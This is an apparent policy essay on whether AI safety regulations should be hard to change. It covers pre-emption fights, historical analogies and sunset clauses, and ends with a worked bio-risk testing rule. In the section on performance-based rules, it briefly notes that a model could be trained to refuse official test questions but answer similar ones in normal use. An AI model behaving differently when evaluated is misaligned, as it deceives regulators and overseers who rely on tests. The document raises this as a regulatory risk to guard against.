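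State rules for the largest developers have become stricter. Illinois is the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents this as part of a broader shift from asking companies to describe their precautions to having someone else check them.

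### Entrenchment or early loosening?

So far there is more evidence of AI safety rules being loosened early than of their becoming entrenched. A president, a company, a state and the EU each relaxed a rule within about three years of its adoption, and two of those rules had not yet taken effect. None of these changes followed a finding that the danger had passed; the reasons were mostly cost, competition, missing standards and a change of government. These cases show that new AI rules can be easy to weaken, but they provide little evidence about whether officials will revise a rule when its technical basis fails.

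A rule is probably easiest to change when it is new, because few companies have paid to comply with it, no agency has built its work around it, and no appeals court has settled its meaning. Those conditions can change, and OpenAI, a large developer, has already endorsed the Illinois law.

The older cases also took much longer to develop. The Red Flag Act was first applied to a light tricycle 16 years after it passed, and the ruling on cosmetic dyes came 29 years after the Delaney Clause. AI changes faster than vehicles or food chemistry did, so a mismatch between rule and technology may appear sooner, but courts and legislatures will not necessarily act any faster. An early test will be how California's legislature responds to the state Department of Technology's first assessment, due by January 2027.

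### Federal pre-emption of state rules

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law pre-empting, or overriding, the states' AI safety rules, despite repeated attempts. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Trump then tried executive action, signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national standard. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) quotes the White House's view that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development". The Federal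 Trade Commission also proposed a policy statement in July. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argues that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law this way.

Political pressure can work without legal force. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah AI bill that passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it.

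A June 2026 discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, contained a sunset clause that would have ended both the new federal duties and the freeze on state laws after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers still objected to the freeze. One of them, Doug Fiefia of Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

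The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the same two members introduced in July, has no expiry date for its limits on the states. It would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names existing California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

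The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the 10^26 threshold by regulation, but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold every two years and consider advances in algorithms. But better algorithms are mainly a reason to lower a threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation.

This would matter more because the ban on state duties has no compute threshold. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, whereas the federal duties begin at 10^26 FLOP. If a company produced a dangerous model with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, it would have no federal duty to report on the risk, and its state could not impose one. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI and protect children. Closing the gap would take another act of Congress.

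By contrast, the bill puts short time limits on the government's power to stop a dangerous model. An emergency order would lapse after 45 days, or 90 days if made final. The Commerce Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding of imminent risk.

The November elections changed the bill's prospects. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will control both houses from January and that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Under this "floor" version, a state could set a stricter rule if the federal one had become too weak, but it could also keep a strict rule after the federal government had good reason to relax the national one.

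Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year.

A pre-emption law would be as hard to repeal as any other federal statute, and companies that relied on its single national standard would have reason to defend it. Delay likewise entrenches state laws. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, warns that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption".

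Illinois's law includes a more reversible solution. The state's agency can designate a federal law as equivalent if that law's incident-reporting and audit requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. Developers that comply with the federal law then count as complying with the Illinois one. If the federal requirements later become too weak, the agency must update its guidance, and developers would again have to meet the state's rules.

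## Arguments for and against making AI safety rules hard to change

Legislators have to decide how firmly to fix an AI safety rule before they know how well it will work. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people see the need, change has become slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies Collingridge's line to AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs this dilemma with the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than legal institutions can.

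Both sides of the argument over entrenchment can cite the Collingridge dilemma. Someone who expects AI companies to become too important to regulate will want firm rules now, while it is still possible to pass them. Someone who worries more about ignorance will reply that firm rules would lock in today's guesses. Collingridge thought the dilemma could be solved, and he favoured decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. This is good advice for most products but harder to follow if one mistake could be permanent.

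### Lessons that writers on AI draw from older rules

Opponents of AI regulation often cite the Red Flag Act. An opinion piece in DC Journal asks whether similar fears about AI will give an advantage to "authoritarian adversaries". It gives the Act's speed limit as 2 mph, although that limit applied only in towns, and presents the Act as a response to the car, which did not yet exist.

*Regulating Complex and Uncertain AI Technologies* (2025), from the American think tank AEI, criticizes the 1865 Act on three grounds. It argues that the Act denied people the benefit of faster travel, targeted the danger of runaway vehicles, which was greater with horses, and kept road users from learning how fast cars could go, so more of them were hurt after repeal. The first criticism is sound. On the second, Parliament was mainly worried about engines frightening horses and blocking lanes. On the third,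 AEI gives no figures for the injuries, and the Act of 1896 still held cars to 12 mph in practice, slower than a horse can run.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, applies the Act to SB 1047, a California bill on large AI models that the governor vetoed in 2024. It also warns against strict early regulation, but it draws a different lesson from American steamboats. An 1838 law required inspectors to certify that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", and local judges with no special knowledge chose the inspectors. An 1852 law specified boiler materials and pressure tests. In 1865 the *Sultana*, which was overloaded and had a badly repaired boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress set up a central inspection service in 1871. This history is hard to reconcile with Pierce's claim that the inspectors of 1852 took the necessary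 measures within five years.

The note concludes that AI law should be both more detailed and more flexible. Those aims conflict if all the detail is in a statute, but much less if the detail is in rules that an agency can amend.

People have drawn more varied lessons from nuclear regulation. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a precedent for regulating technology. A commenter in *Responsible nuclear power*, an online discussion among effective altruists, calls nuclear and vaccine safety the least helpful analogies because the NRC and the FDA ignore the deaths their caution causes. "Ignore" is too strong for the NRC, which has rejected safety equipment because of its cost.

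In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend the older rules. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to reconsider LNT and ALARA without well-tested replacements. Their account helps explain the timing of the recent changes, but opponents were already petitioning against both in 2015, and the NRC has kept LNT.

Other writers doubt that there should be rules for AI as such. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that effective regulation deals with a technology's effects. The Spectator Australia makes a similar case about electricity, which governments regulate through building codes and product standards instead of one general law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) agrees with the scholar Maas that AI, unlike space travel, mostly changes activities that existing law already covers. This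 approach works well for AI in hiring or medicine, but less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because there is no employer or hospital to regulate.

### The case for rules that are hard to change

A safety rule becomes harder to support once it stops a company from releasing a product. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause development once pausing might have meant falling behind competitors. If a simple majority or a single company can loosen a rule, it may be dropped just when it would start to have an effect.

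The Delaney Clause only partly supports this argument. Regulators enforced it against six flavourings that few people would miss, but Congress suspended it for saccharin and removed pesticides from its scope when farmers stood to lose products they relied on. Legal obstacles seem to stop small interests better than large ones, and the leading AI companies are a large interest. National rivalry adds to the pressure to weaken AI safety rules, because a domestic law does not bind foreign developers.

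Some AI harms may also be impossible to undo. The FAA could restrict some 787s again when it found cracked engine blades, but a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall the copies. This is a good reason to require evidence before release and to make rules hard to loosen, but not to make them hard to tighten, since a rule that is too weak needs correcting. Delay can also cause permanent harm, for instance if patients die before an AI-designed drug reaches them.

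A stable rule also helps companies plan. If the rule might change, a developer deciding how much to spend on safety has to guess whether its competitors will face the same cost next year. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) suggest in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that regulated companies may prefer a poor rule to one that keeps changing. They also ask whether it is fair to make someone comply with a rule that may soon be softened. The costly changes to unfinished reactors after Three Mile Island support their concern about changing rules. But those changes made the rules stricter, and the backfit rule that followed limits only new requirements.

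### The case against

The FAA could relax its twin-engine rule safely because it could count engine shutdowns, but AI has no comparable measure. *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) notes that AI lacks universally accepted benchmarks and warns that outcome-based rules could therefore be catastrophically lenient. That lack is also a reason not to write any one benchmark into a law that is hard to amend.

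More data alone would not make the evidence for AI models as strong as the evidence for aircraft engines. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million uses without a failure. A popular model might handle that many in a day, but ordinary use does not show how it would respond to determined attackers. Developers also often replace a model within months, whereas the FAA normally wanted 250,000 hours of experience with the same type of engine. Every copy of a model also shares the same flaws. AI failures may therefore be more like the 1983 Eastern Air Lines flight, when one maintenance mistake stopped all three engines, than like two engines stopping independently.

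A rule fitted to today's systems can also become stricter or weaker without anyone deciding to change it. SB 1047 covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. If the cost fell at a steady rate, about 28% a year, the run would have dropped below $100 million by about the end of 2025, and the bill would no longer have covered it. By 2029 a developer could have used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and stayed exempt. Cheaper computing would have weakened the bill, much as better detection made the Delaney Clause stricter. An early draft had also covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold, but political pressure led to that clause's removal.

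Strict rules can also protect established companies. The largest American meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged public trust in their products. They then backed the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, on condition that taxpayers paid for the inspections. Smaller competitors struggled with the cost of complying. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns of a similar result if only large AI companies can afford to comply. The state AI laws reduce this risk by exempting smaller developers from the main requirements.

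Finally, an unpopular rule may provoke a backlash that removes good rules along with bad ones. When Parliament abolished the widely ignored 20 mph limit in 1930, it left cars with no general limit and had to impose a new one within five years. The NRC's proposal to drop ALARA, when it could have added a clear stopping point, may be another case. But rigid rules don't usually lead to this kind of backlash. Parliament kept the old rules for heavy vehicles in 1896, and Congress tightened pesticide standards in the same Act that exempted pesticides from the Delaney Clause.

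All these comparisons are weakest on speed, because AI changes much faster. The twin-engine rule stayed in force for perhaps ten years after the reason for it had gone, and the main drawbacks were longer routes and half-empty jumbo jets. Ten years would cover many generations of AI models. A bad rule would do more damage in that time, but a mistaken relaxation could also do harm before anyone reviewed it.

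### Sunset clauses

*An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) cites earlier research indicating that sunset clauses make a statute more likely to pass. *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005) found that governments use these clauses to win approval for disputed bills, such as counterterrorism laws.

There is less evidence that sunset clauses remove outdated rules. Wegrich and colleagues studied nine countries and the EU and concluded that the clauses had done little to reduce the regulatory burden. An expiry date alerts the people who want to keep a rule, and they are usually better organised than the officials trying to cut it. Parliament's repeated renewal of the 20 mph limit fits this finding. In Israel, however, most temporary laws did expire, according to Bar-Siman-Tov's *New Study Explores Relationship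 Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (2017). Temporary laws rose from 3.5% of new laws in the first parliament to 15.4% in the nineteenth, but he found that they had little to do with experiment or better regulation.

Many American states apply sunsets to whole agencies. According to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026), the latest round of reviews in Texas produced 100 proposed changes to statutes and should save $135 million over five years. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that economic output per person rose by about 27% within ten years of a state adopting sunsets. An effect that large is hard to believe, and it shrank when the researchers left out poorly matched states. The gains also faded after about five years, perhaps because the first reviews had dealt with the worst agencies. Neither result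 shows whether safety rules improved.

If a safety rule has a sunset clause, its opponents can let it expire instead of having to repeal it. In Congress, one committee or a determined minority of senators may be able to block renewal or demand concessions for allowing it. A sunset clause is therefore safer for a detailed testing method than for the basic duty to test.

### Compulsory review

Compulsory review keeps a rule in force but requires officials to re-examine it on a schedule. McCray and colleagues looked at 32 American efforts to revisit old rules. More than half failed the researchers' first check because nobody could confirm that the review had happened or had changed anything important. Only five programmes both gathered new evidence and used it to revise rules.

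Air pollution is the fullest example. Congress ordered the EPA to review its air quality standards every five years, starting in 1980. The agency was often late and began some reviews only after lawsuits, but it tightened some standards and relaxed others. As studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, it moved from limiting all airborne particles to limiting those under 10 micrometres and then those under 2.5. Congress also paid for research aimed at the coming reviews, which gave scientists a reason to keep studying the problem, whereas the ban on supersonic flight discouraged research into the problem it addressed.

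Reviews of EU laws are common but often late. According to the European Union's *Ex-post review of EU legislation*, auditors examined 85 reviews that EU law required between 2013 and 2016 and found that the Commission delivered 69 of them late, by about a year on average. The European Parliament responded to 17 of 77 reports within six months, and the Council to 27. A review in November 2013 warned that the official emissions test for cars might not reflect real driving, but the Commission did not use that warning in its assessment for a new emissions law two months later. In September 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that detected the test and reduced emissions only during it.

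An agency can satisfy a review requirement with a report that nobody acts on. A rich company can also use each review to reopen the same argument until its opponents can no longer afford to take part.

### Delegated powers

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favours open-ended standards that let regulators respond without the law specifying in advance what evidence they need. The FAA had this kind of freedom when it authorised exceptions for twin-engine aircraft. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had at least as much, but many lacked the knowledge to use it well.

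A regulator can misuse such a power to favour companies or to coerce them. Officials who hope for jobs in the industry may raise a threshold to please it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* also describes a regulator that demands backdoors into AI systems, or punishes companies that have fallen out of political favour. It recommends waiting periods before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings and enough in-house expertise to check what companies claim. Legislators can also set a range for the threshold and require the regulator to publish its reasons for each change. Since *Loper Bright*, they need to state clearly that the choice within that range belongs to the regulator.

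### Performance-based rules and fixed goals

*Regulatory Markets* (2023) distinguishes performance-based rules from management-based ones, which require a company to assess its own risks and plan how to handle them. The state AI laws are mostly management-based, because each company writes its own safety framework. Companies can abuse this freedom by choosing tests they expect to pass.

New Zealand's leaky houses are the standard warning about performance-based rules, yet according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the government replaced the failed system in 2004 with a more conservative one that was still performance-based. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese asks governments to compare the likely failures of such standards with those of the alternatives. One such failure is designing a product to pass the test, as Volkswagen did with cars that met emissions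 limits in official tests but not on the road. An AI developer could similarly train a model to refuse the questions in an official test but answer similar ones in ordinary use.

Legislators can also fix a broad goal in law and leave open how to measure and achieve it. "Adequate protection" has survived in nuclear law since 1954 because the NRC could change what the phrase required. Such a phrase gives companies little certainty, as the dispute over "reasonably" in ALARA showed, and a regulator that dislikes the goal can interpret it so loosely that it has little effect.

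### Staged relaxation

An AI version of staged relaxation might let a developer release a model to a few hundred vetted users, then to paying customers, then to everyone, with each step depending on the results of the previous one. This would produce some of the service record that AI lacks. It would also be reversible until the developer published the weights. But a company could pick harmless users for the early stages, and a clean record with them would be little evidence of what attackers could do with the model. The steps could also be rushed to meet commercial deadlines, much as the head of the FAA told his staff in 1988 to speed up the 180-minute decision.

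### A testing rule worked through

A legislature that wants to keep AI models from helping untrained people make biological weapons could set the goal, the trigger and the default outcomes in a statute. An agency would then choose the test and its pass mark.

| Part of the rule | Provision |
|---|---|
| Goal | No release of a model that substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon |
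| Trigger | Training above 10^25 FLOP, or performance equal to a model that already had to be tested |
| Test | Volunteers attempt harmless substitute tasks, half with the model and half with only an internet search |
| Pass mark | The model adds less than 10 percentage points to the success rate, at the top of the 95% confidence interval |
| Evidence for loosening | Two years of passes and no serious incident among models of similar ability |
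| Evidence for tightening | One confirmed serious incident, or proof that outsiders can bypass the safeguards |
| Who decides | A scientific panel publishes its advice, and the agency accepts or rejects it within 90 days |
| If the agency does nothing | Advice to tighten takes effect, but advice to loosen does not |
| If nobody renews the test after three years | The test lapses, but the goal remains |

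If 20% of volunteers succeed with a search engine and 22% with the model, the measured difference is 2 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about 11 points, so the true difference could be as high as 13 and the model fails. With 400 in each group, the margin is about 6 points, so the true difference could be as high as 8 and the model passes. A developer that believes its model is safe therefore has a reason to pay for a larger study. A model that fails could still go to vetted users while the developer improves its safeguards and tests it again.

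The performance part of the trigger replaces the clause removed from SB 1047, and would cover models that reach the same ability with less computation. The separate panel is modelled on American air safety, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and the FAA writes the rules. McCray and colleagues found a similar separation in all five of the programmes they judged successful.

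If the test lapsed, each developer would have to convince an independent auditor by some other method that its model met the goal. This prevents an old test from binding officials indefinitely, as the Delaney Clause's did, and leaves opponents of the rule little to gain from blocking the test's renewal.

People could still abuse the arrangement. A developer might train its model on the substitute tasks, so the agency would have to keep them secret and assign the testers itself. A government that disliked the rule could leave seats on the panel empty, so that nobody could recommend tightening it. If the agency failed to act, an overcautious panel could make the rule stricter every year, because loosening it requires the agency to act. Developers would need the right to ask a court to order a decision, as campaigners did when the EPA's air quality reviews were late.

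The pass mark would be the weakest part, because nobody knows how much a ten-point rise in success on substitute tasks would add to the risk of a real attack. At first, it would have little more basis than the sixty-yard distance in the Act of 1865, which is a good reason to let the agency change it.
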